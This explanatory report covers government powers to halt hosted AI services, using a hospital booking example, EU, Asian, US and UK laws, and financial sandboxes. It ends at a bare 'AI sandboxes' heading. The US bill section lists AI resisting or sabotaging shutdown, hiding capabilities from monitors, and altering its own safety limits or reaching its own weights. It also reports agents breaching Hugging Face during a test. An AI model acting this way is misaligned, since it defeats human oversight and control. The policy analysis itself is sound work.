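# Government power to shut down AI services that customers depend on

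## What stopping an AI service involves

A government shuts down an AI service when a public authority orders the company behind it to stop offering all or part of it, temporarily or permanently. The legal power to give that order is called a stop power. Authorities have long held stop powers over other hazards, but those over AI are more recent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the US aviation regulator grounded two versions of the Boeing 737 in 2019, and that EU countries must close chemical sites whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Under a Vietnamese law in force since March 2026, state agencies can require a company to suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident. The European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. In the United States, two members of the House introduced a bill in July 2026 that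 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

Banks, hospitals, armies and ordinary users have built AI services into their daily work. Shutting one down affects them as well as the company ordered to do it, and it is unclear whether a government can still carry out a shutdown.

### From a customer's software to the model

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Many customers never have the weights, and their software instead sends requests to a hosted model, which runs on computers belonging to its maker or to a cloud company (a firm that rents out computing over the internet).

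The AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, gives each side of this arrangement a legal name. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for payment or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for more than personal purposes.

Imagine a hospital whose appointment system runs on a hosted model. The hospital is a deployer. A patient writes to ask for a later heart scan on Monday, and this happens:

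1. The hospital's booking program combines the patient's message with a list of free slots and makes a request out of them.
2. The program attaches a digital key, which identifies the hospital as a paying customer, and sends the request to a cloud reseller, a company that sells access to other firms' models alongside its own computing.
3. The reseller checks the key, counts the usage for the bill and passes the request to the servers where the model runs.
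4. The model produces a short text: cancel the 9.00 scan, book the 14.30.
5. The booking program reads the text, changes the hospital's calendar and sends the patient a confirmation.

Somebody could stop the service at any point in this chain. The hospital can switch off its own program or block its access to the calendar. The reseller can cancel the hospital's key or close its account. Whoever runs the model's servers can stop them from responding. The servers also depend on processors and electricity, so somebody could stop the service there too.

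Perez lists six such places in systems that act with little human supervision, and a cut at any one of them is only partly effective. If the model stops responding after step 4, the booking program may still carry out the instruction it already has. If the program's own server goes down, the model keeps serving everyone else. Cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need. None of the six cuts undoes step 5 or withdraws a confirmation that has already gone out. If the halt comes after the old appointment is cancelled but before the new one is booked, the patient is left without a scan.

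The same model can run on servers controlled by different companies, depending on how the hospital bought access. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, sells them in two ways through AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In the first, called Bedrock, AWS runs the model. It copies the model maker's software into accounts that AWS owns, and model makers have no access to those accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. In the second, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the model, while AWS checks the customer's credentials and sends the bill.

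A hospital that buys Claude on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, pays through Microsoft and holds a Microsoft subscription, a key and a deployment (its own named connection to the model). Somebody can also cancel any of these. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that Anthropic operates the model, on Azure's machines or on its own. By contrast, Microsoft itself runs the Azure models that come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

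A regulator who wants to stop the hospital's model has to know which platform the hospital uses to reach it. An order to Anthropic alone does not switch off a copy on Bedrock, because Anthropic cannot access the accounts where that copy runs. AWS has to act too. Customers can also run their work on more than one platform and switch when one fails, a practice Anthropic mentions in its guidance, so stopping the model on one platform may only move the traffic to another.

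The law can add to the confusion. Under the AI Act, Perez notes, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes one, becomes its provider. The company that trained and still runs the model is then no longer the system's provider, and owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help. A small software company that sells a booking tool under its own brand could therefore have the duty to act without controlling any of the servers.

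All of this assumes a hosted model. Some developers publish their weights, and a hospital with suitable computers could download them and run the model itself, with no key to cancel and no reseller to receive an order. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a short paper, says that in an emergency, shutting down AI systems is fairly straightforward while they remain in data centres but much harder once they have spread to personal computers and the like.

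*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty techniques for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. These are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to remove its built-in controls. A government power to stop AI services is therefore easier to apply to hosted models, and most of what follows concerns them.

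### The range of stops

An order can stop only part of an AI service, and the narrowest stop suspends one user while everyone else keeps access. Perez reports that under technical requirements a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, a company suspends a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now in the U.S. Congress, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring large AI companies to be able to respond in steps, depending on how severe and immediate the risk is. They could slow a model down, ration its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or shut it down. They could also move whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, the only step meant to keep customers' work going. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could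 disrupt critical infrastructure.

For the hospital, the main kinds of stop differ a good deal:

| Stop | What the authority orders | What happens at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a function | The model may no longer do one thing, such as read free-text messages | Patients pick slots from a menu; booking goes on |
| Restricting a group of users | The provider must shut out, say, all health-care customers | Booking stops, though a shop using the same model notices nothing |
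| Suspension | The whole service halts for a time | Booking stops until the authority lifts the order |
| Withdrawal | The product leaves the market | New customers cannot buy it; existing ones may or may not keep it |
| Revocation | The company loses its permission to operate | Everything the company sells under that permission stops |

The entry for withdrawal is uncertain because of the legal wording. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is a separate term that covers taking a system out of service or disabling its use. If a hospital runs the software on its own computers, a withdrawal stops other hospitals from buying the product, but only a recall affects the hospital that already has it. The distinction is less clear for a hosted model, because the provider supplies the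 model afresh at every request, so a withdrawal may require it to stop supplying existing customers as well as new ones.

An authority can revoke permission to operate only where it has been granted. Banks and nuclear plants need such permission, but AI companies often do not. The US executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI sets up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models before their release, and Perez points out that the section creating it expressly authorises no compulsory licence. Where no licence exists, an authority must use one of the other kinds of stop.

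### Legal power and practical power

A regulator can have the legal power to stop an AI service without the practical power, which is the ability to bring the stop about with consequences the regulator will accept. Perez describes this mismatch in AI systems that act on their own: the body with the legal authority may lack the technical means, the party best placed to see the danger may have neither, and the company that earns money from the service has little reason to interrupt it.

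He also tried to measure the gap by having two language models from rival laboratories independently sort about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and systems that act on their own, the technical means were mostly absent. This difference is a more useful finding than the 80 per cent figure. A database of reported harms leaves out dangers that somebody stopped early and harms that nobody noticed, so the figure cannot be applied to AI services in general.

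Perez's categories concern authority and technical capacity. Once customers depend on a service, the practical power to stop it requires more than the technical means to do so and rests on three conditions.

**The order must reach the right system.** In the hospital's case, it must stop the faulty model on the route the hospital uses, and preferably nothing else. An order can stop one copy of a model while another keeps running. It can also stop too much. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive* (2026), a US directive of June 2026 against access by foreign nationals led the company to disable two Claude models for all customers.

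**The loss to customers must be bearable.** Suddenly shutting down a booking system can hurt people, most of whom had no part in the fault that prompted the shutdown. Chemical plants pose a similar problem. A running plant contains heat, pressure and reactive material that a sudden halt can release, so operators shut it down in a fixed order. Even where workers face imminent danger, US law provides for stopping the work "in a safe and orderly manner".

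Perez argues that institutions using AI depend on the provider more completely than any earlier deployer depended on a manufacturer. An airline does not build its aircraft, but it employs engineers and flight-data staff who can challenge the manufacturer, whereas a hospital cannot inspect its AI model. This argument addresses who can detect a fault, but not how much harm a shutdown would cause, because a hospital that knows nothing about how its model works may still have a second supplier or a paper diary.

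How much disruption is acceptable also depends on the danger. A regulator might accept a week of chaos at reception desks to stop a model that gives patients wrong drug doses, but not over a badly worded privacy notice.

**The authority must be willing to act.** A regulator who can stop a service but once chooses not to still has the power to stop it. But if officials never sign an order that would hurt many customers, a provider with many customers can plan on that, and the power no longer affects what the provider does. Willingness depends partly on the other two conditions, because an official will sign a narrow order that does little harm far more readily than a broad one that does a lot. Even when both conditions hold, an official may refuse to act, for instance out of fear of being wrong in public.

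Suppose that on a Friday night the regulator learns that the hospital's model, when asked in a certain way, gives callers other patients' details. The law lets the regulator halt the model at once, and the provider can comply within minutes because in this case it runs its own servers. But the hospital would have no other way to book patients on Monday, because it closed its telephone desk when it bought the system and its calendar accepts entries only from the booking program.

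The halt would do the hospital little harm over the weekend, but problems would begin at eight on Monday morning, fifty-eight hours later. The staff cannot bring in another model or reopen the telephone desk in that time. If they could, the harm would be small and the official on duty could approve the halt without worry. She does not know how many other hospitals are in the same position, and the people who could tell her work for the provider, which would like to keep the model running. The leak continues for as long as she waits.

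## Which laws let a government stop an AI service

Whether the official on duty could lawfully halt the hospital's model depends on the country she works in. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. He asks of any such rule what people can halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies the halt, and whose knowledge of the danger counts. None of the forty fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the service may resume.

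### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies and gives powers to public authorities. Several of its rules apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients, and AI that is a safety part of certain regulated products. The national authorities in the table are market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale.

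| Article | Who acts | When | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider of a high-risk system | When designing it | Let the person overseeing the system interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state |
| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it at once, and inform deployers |
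| 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | It has reason to think that normal use puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Suspend its use, and inform the provider and the authority |
| 79 | National authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and ban the system nationally if the company does not act |
| 80 | National authority | A provider has wrongly classed a system as not high-risk | Order the provider to meet the high-risk rules |
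| 81 | European Commission | Another member state objects to a national ban, or the Commission doubts that it is lawful | Decide whether the ban was justified; if it was, the other member states must act too |
| 82 | National authority | A high-risk system obeys the Act but still endangers people | Order the company to remove the danger |
| 93 | European Commission | It considers the step necessary and appropriate | Request that the maker of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it |

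Articles 14, 20 and 26(5) leave the decision to stop an AI system to companies and their staff. Perez complains that rules requiring a stop button rarely specify who may press it, when, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody presses it. For instance, Article 14 gives no guidance on whether a booking system is in a safe state if it is halted after cancelling one scan but before booking the next.

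The public powers in Articles 79 to 82 take time to use. The authority first evaluates the system. It then gives the company a deadline of at most fifteen working days to act, and can impose a national ban only if the company fails to do so. Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, the company has at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order, unless the matter is too urgent. The authority must also give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. Other member states then have three months to object to a ban. If one does, the Commission has six months to decide.

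These articles would be little help to the official on a Friday night. A tool that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, so most of the Act's requirements do not apply to it, and she may find no breach to base an order on. Data protection law would help her more. An order under it led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy in 2023.

Article 93 is the Act's most direct power over the models themselves. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", with no further test. To ask for safety measures, it also needs a serious and substantiated concern about EU-wide risk. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding. Although these are formally requests, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,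 which it can contest in the EU's courts.

The Commission and the national authorities can use their powers from 2 August 2026. The 2024 text set the same date for most high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14, 20 and 26(5). The digital omnibus, an amending package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, hospitals have no duty under Article 26(5) to suspend a dangerous triage system before December 2027, and national authorities have few requirements to enforce under Article 79 until then.

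### China, Korea and Vietnam

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators order a provider to correct a violation, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The violation can concern what the model writes, so this power extends well beyond safety. The internet regulator can also have Chinese bodies take technical steps against a foreign service that breaks Chinese law.

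Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to an emergency shutdown power. The head of a central government agency can request a shutdown to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has good reason not to. Korea's separate AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a breach of its AI duties, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring the order. The hospital's leak exposes patients' private information but injures nobody, so a Korean official would have to rely on the weaker AI Basic Act order or on privacy law.

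Vietnam's law allows suspension or recall of an AI system after a serious incident. Systems already in use have eighteen months to comply in health, education and finance, where a halt would do the most harm, and twelve months elsewhere. During that time, authorities can still suspend or end a system they judge likely to cause serious damage.

### The United States: the AI Kill Switch Act

No U.S. federal statute creates a power to stop AI services. According to Perez, state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it. When the federal government wanted two Claude models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, in a directive it never published.

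The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would give the government power to stop an AI service. It would apply to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system, or a product containing it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates would also need to have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

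The definition does not cover the hospital. It might cover Amazon for the copies of Claude that Amazon runs on Bedrock, if Amazon earns enough from them. An order could then go to the company that runs the servers, which would remove one obstacle described in the previous section. The definition would not cover a developer that publishes its weights but hosts nothing.

An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four things:

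- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

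None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might therefore not have covered a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced it. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the breach began inside an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may be why it fits the case badly.

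The hospital's leak would not qualify either, unless it caused $100 million in damage. The bill also requires that the incident has already happened. In June 2026 the government acted because someone had shown a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic objected that nobody had shown any harm. Such a demonstration alone would not justify an order under the bill.

Once the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the procedure runs as follows:

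1. The Secretary orders action proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can mean suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, cutting off all users, or shutting the system down.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and its operating records, notifies operators and users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department checks compliance, through an audit or an on-site inspection for example, and the Secretary reports the incident and the order to Congress.
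4. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
5. The Secretary has five days to decide. If none comes, the petition has failed.
6. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within sixty days of the order.

A company could therefore be shut down for a week before it received its first answer. The hospital would get a notice, but customers could not challenge the order, because the bill gives the right to petition and go to court only to the company that received the order.

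The bill does take customers into account at an earlier stage, when the Secretary writes rules on what companies must be able to do. The Secretary must then consider the graduated measures described in the previous section and the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The clause on emergency orders contains no such duty. It measures proportionality against the incident, so a fully proportionate order could still close a thousand booking desks. The Secretary would probably weigh that damage anyway, but a court reviewing the order would find no duty to do so in that clause. Adding the duty to consider infrastructure to the emergency clause would fix this, but it would also give providers with many customers an argument against every order.

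A company that broke the bill's emergency clause could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the maximum fine would be crushing. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more each day than the maximum fine. Another clause, which allows the Attorney General to ask a federal court for an order, may be more effective against the largest providers.

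The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who wrote it with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat and his party will control the House.

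### The FRONTIER Act and approval before release

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would, as introduced, stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, and has said he would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a maximum.

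A government could also require developers to get approval before they release a model, but the executive order of June 2026 did not require this. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request. Perez notes that OpenAI did so under protest and that the delay was based on voluntary agreements.

Unlike using a kill switch, refusing to approve a new model before release takes nothing away from anyone, because no customer has built on it yet. This advantage shrinks as soon as the regulator approves the model. If a fault appears a year later, the regulator would disrupt customers by stopping the model, just as any other authority would, and would also face the embarrassment of having approved it.

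### Britain's rejected kill switch

Britain has debated shutdown powers more directly than any other country. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding them to a cyber security bill, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the campaign group worked with him on the proposal. Eleven other MPs backed it, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the government make regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk.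 The amendment defined catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe large-scale harm to human life.

It covered practical matters more fully than the American bill did. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. The minister would have had seven days to explain the order to Parliament.

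The amendment's right to go to the High Court applied only to enforcement, when officials themselves close premises or turn off machines because an operator has broken the rules. A company would have had to challenge the original direction through ordinary judicial review. The High Court could have ordered compensation, which the American bill does not mention.

Like the American emergency clause, the amendment did not require the government to weigh how a shutdown would affect customers. The omission is more serious here because the minister could have closed an entire data centre. Large-scale disruption to essential services was one of the harms that would have justified an order, and closing a data centre that hosts hospital and bank systems could cause the same harm.

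In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that the proposed power would help if someone used British data centres to mount cyber attacks, or if a developer were building a dangerously capable system on British soil. He also argued that a country that cannot "pull the plug" on such a threat at home is not truly sovereign over AI.

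The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026) but did not add it to the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a kill switch in the House of Lords. The government refused, answering that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. According to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it stayed available abroad or somebody built another one there.

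That answer holds if the aim is to keep a dangerous model out of the world or to stop an attack launched from servers in another country, because a British order can do neither. It is weaker against the amendment, which was about an AI system that was already damaging networks from a data centre. Switching off that copy would have helped, whatever happened to copies elsewhere. In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, raised a different objection when he rejected calls for a law that would force companies to allow testing. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he warned that legislation could leave Britain without access to the most advanced models, which come from the United States and China.

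Some evidence on that risk comes from research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU (cited in Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Britain had no general AI law, so if the two places are otherwise alike, the EU's stricter rules can account for a difference of at most about four percentage points. The figures reflect everyday regulation, so they are weak evidence of how companies would react to an emergency power that a minister might never use.

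Others thought the switch was the wrong tool. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent does more damage than the agent. He would rather companies knew exactly which credentials each agent holds and could revoke them one at a time. His argument works well against closing data centres, but less well against the amendment's other option of shutting down a single AI system. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports a further objection, that Britain also needs to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. MPs had already rejected a proposal for a national strategy on that subject by 255 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and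 Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

### The power the British government wanted instead

While rejecting the kill switch, the government asked for a different power in the same bill. Its amendments, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated 4 September, would let a minister direct an organisation that carries on an essential activity to stop using a particular supplier's goods or services, or to remove or disable them. The minister would have to judge that using the supplier creates, or could create, a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be anywhere in the world.

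Such an order goes to the customer, so the minister could tell a hospital to stop sending patients' messages to a model while the provider kept serving everyone else. EU rules already give financial supervisors a similar power over banks' technology suppliers. Because the customer is in Britain, the order works even when the model runs abroad, which removes the government's main objection to the kill switch. But the government would need a separate direction for each customer or class of customers, and thousands of businesses outside the essential sectors would keep using the model.

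The threshold is also far lower than in Sobel's amendment, since a possible risk to national security is enough and nobody has to show that a catastrophe is likely. But the procedure protects customers better. Before giving a direction, the minister must consult the customer and the supplier as far as practicable, then allow a reasonable period for any step the customer has to take. Parliament must first approve the regulations that specify which kinds of organisation can receive directions, although in urgent cases the minister can make them at once and seek approval within 28 days. National security can override the duty to consult, and the minister can order the hospital to keep the direction secret. A customer that disobeys faces penalties. Lord Clement-Jones proposed that the Upper Tribunal hear appeals against these penalties on their merits, in place of the more limited review that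 courts give to government decisions.

In October the government added a clause about AI incidents, but none of three accounts of it describes a power to halt a service. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause will help the government understand how such incidents happen and prevent a repeat, and that detailed rules will come later. Smith, who opposes the clause, describes wide powers to inspect AI companies anywhere and test their models, with sanctions for those that do not comply. Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, thinks the clause is too weak. He writes in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent, but leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary.

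By late November 2026 the bill was back in the Commons, where MPs debated the AI clause the Lords had added. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, is also seeking an international agreement. One of his four principles, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.

### How often a missing law is the problem

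All of these proposals assume that governments lack the authority to act. Perez's study of reported incidents is the best available test of that assumption. He identified 632 cases in which somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did, and in 506 of them (80 per cent) the missing element was legal authority.

The total of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez's protocol counted harmful content as a legal gap, so a deepfake that stayed online was coded as one by definition. If the rule settled 300 of the 506 cases, legal authority would be missing in 206 of the other 332, or 62 per cent, which is still a majority but a much less striking one. The rule is also debatable, because a website that leaves a deepfake online often has the right to delete it under its own terms.

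Perez fixed the coding protocol before coding began, which kept him from adjusting the categories to suit the results. He used two language models from different laboratories so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's quirks. But models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people who know the cases. The models also had to assess whether a stop would have been possible when none had happened, using reports that focused mostly on the harm.

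Perez found that the technical means to stop systems that act on their own were mostly absent. This finding does not depend on the content rule, and it is more relevant to the bills. An order to stop such a system may achieve little unless somebody has already built the means to carry it out. The Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies maintain a working shutdown capability could therefore matter more than the emergency power that gave the bill its name.

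Perez likewise would require companies to keep the ability to stop a system at every point where somebody could halt it. He would also give authorities emergency power over the infrastructure on which AI runs, as Sobel's amendment did. He would give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop, so the official on duty would no longer depend on the provider's staff for the facts. He expects some stops to fail, and wants institutions to keep fallbacks that work without AI, which for the hospital would mean keeping the telephone desk.

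## Stopping a trial in a financial sandbox

Financial regulators already make some firms plan for a shutdown before they have any customers. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm offers a new service to a limited number of real customers for a few months, under rules that the regulator relaxes or tailors for the trial. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, set out the idea in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) and took its first applications in June 2016. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published guidelines for its own sandbox that November.

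### How a trial runs

Take a start-up whose app uses an AI model to pay people's rent and household bills. Firms that provide payment services in Britain generally need the FCA's permission, and this one wants to try out its app before it seeks a full licence. Under the procedure in the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the trial would go like this:

1. The firm applies online and describes the test it has in mind. FCA staff take two to three weeks to decide whether the application deserves a full assessment. There is no appeal.
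2. A panel of senior FCA staff considers the proposal, usually within another eight to twelve weeks.
3. An accepted firm gets a case officer, and the two spend about four weeks preparing the test.
4. The firm applies for a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers the agreed test and nothing else.
5. It takes on customers, up to the agreed limit, and runs the test for around six months.
6. It leaves the sandbox and sends the FCA a final report within three months.
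7. If it wants to carry on, it applies for a "variation of permission", which removes the restrictions.

Much of the protection for customers when a trial stops comes from the testing plan. Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, the plan should contain a timeline, measures of success, limits on customers or transactions, customer safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy. The FCA strictly limits the size of tests, partly so that a failed test cannot endanger the financial system. According to the FCA's 2022 guide for applicants, the sandbox does not accept firms that want to test deposit-taking, insurance underwriting or running a trading venue. The FCA gives complexity as the reason, but the exclusion also means that no trial can cut people off from their bank deposits.

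In return, the firm gets some relief from the rules. The FCA can waive one of its own rules that is too burdensome for a small test, or explain how it would interpret one. It can also issue a "no enforcement action" letter, which promises not to discipline the firm over the test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the letter lasts only as long as the test and does not limit what the firm owes its customers.

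Singapore's sandbox is similar but sets out the limits in more detail. Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016), a firm proposes start and end dates, the type of customer, a maximum number of customers, and ceilings on transactions or on the cash it holds. It must justify each of these and estimate the largest loss the product could cause. The Authority may relax its requirements on capital, track record and management experience, but not its rules on confidentiality, money laundering or the handling of customers' money. A firm that wants to make a material change to its product must ask at least a month ahead and keep running the old version while it waits.

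The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2019) describe a faster route into the sandbox for low-risk products. It started with insurance broking and organised markets. The Authority aims to decide on applications within 21 days. Every firm accepts the same standard conditions and reports on its progress every two months.

### Ending a trial early

The FCA requires every firm to write an exit plan so that the test "can be closed down at any point" with as little harm to customers as possible, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The 2015 paper does not list the FCA's own grounds for closing a test, but it proposes that the FCA should "reserve the right to close the trial" even where it has promised not to discipline the firm. In the same paper, the FCA expects a product to offer "a good prospect of identifiable benefit to consumers"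 throughout the test, and an app that began to miss rent payments would fail that condition. The FCA's regular powers also apply, because the firm holds a real, though restricted, licence. When the FCA considered exempting trial firms from licensing, it counted the loss of those powers among the drawbacks.

The Monetary Authority is more explicit. Under its 2016 guidelines, a trial ends when:

- the Authority is not satisfied that the trial "has achieved its intended purpose", judged by the outcomes and schedule it agreed with the firm;
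- the firm cannot meet the full legal requirements at the end of the period;
- someone discovers a flaw whose risks to customers or the financial system "outweigh the benefits", and the firm "acknowledges that the flaw cannot be resolved" in time;
- the Authority terminates the trial "due to reasons such as" a breach of its conditions;
- the firm decides to leave.

The third ground gives the Authority limited power. The Authority narrowed it after consulting on a draft, Conventus Law (2016) reports, so that a flaw ends the trial only if its risks exceed the product's benefits. The firm must also admit that it cannot fix the flaw in time. If the bill-paying app began sending rent to the wrong landlords, its founders could say that a repair was two weeks away, and the third ground would not apply. The Authority would have to use the fourth ground, where the words "such as" let it act for reasons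 other than a breach. Sandbox Express avoids the problem because the Authority can withdraw its approval "at any time", which amounts to revoking the licence or exemption.

Both regulators also impose duties on firms towards their customers when a trial ends. In Singapore, the firm must ensure that "any existing obligation to its customers" has been "fully fulfilled or addressed" before it leaves. Its application must include a transition plan for customers and a plan to warn them before a termination. The bill-paying firm would therefore have to pay the bills it had already accepted, or return them in time for customers to pay them.

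The FCA's principle is that retail customers "should not bear the risks of sandbox testing". They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, and can claim from a compensation scheme if the firm fails. Both bodies cover only services within their remit. The FCA adds safeguards to suit the product. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad often had to guarantee full refunds of any customer money they lost. Another firm promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95 per cent of the value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover those loans.

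Customers of Sandbox Express get less protection because they cannot use Singapore's dispute resolution scheme for financial customers. They also get a clearer warning, because before signing up they acknowledge in writing that the service may end during the trial, at the firm's choice or on the Authority's orders.

With arrangements like these, a regulator can stop a trial at little risk. Suppose the app has 500 customers who each put up to £1,000 of bills through it every month, so that at most £500,000 a month depends on it. Ten employees making fifty calls a day each could speak to every customer in one working day. Most of the customers were paying their own bills a few weeks earlier and can do so again. The order goes to one firm with one licence, so it stops only the intended service. If the order is a mistake, it inconveniences 500 people, who have a route to compensation.

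Stopping a trial safely depends on customers treating the service as temporary, and in Britain they do not always know that it is. The FCA may require firms to tell retail customers about the test, but lists this among its additional safeguards. In its 2015 paper, it considered allowing tests on people who were unaware of them, if the other safeguards were good enough. A customer who doesn't know the app is on trial has less reason to keep another way of paying the rent.

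### AI sandboxes

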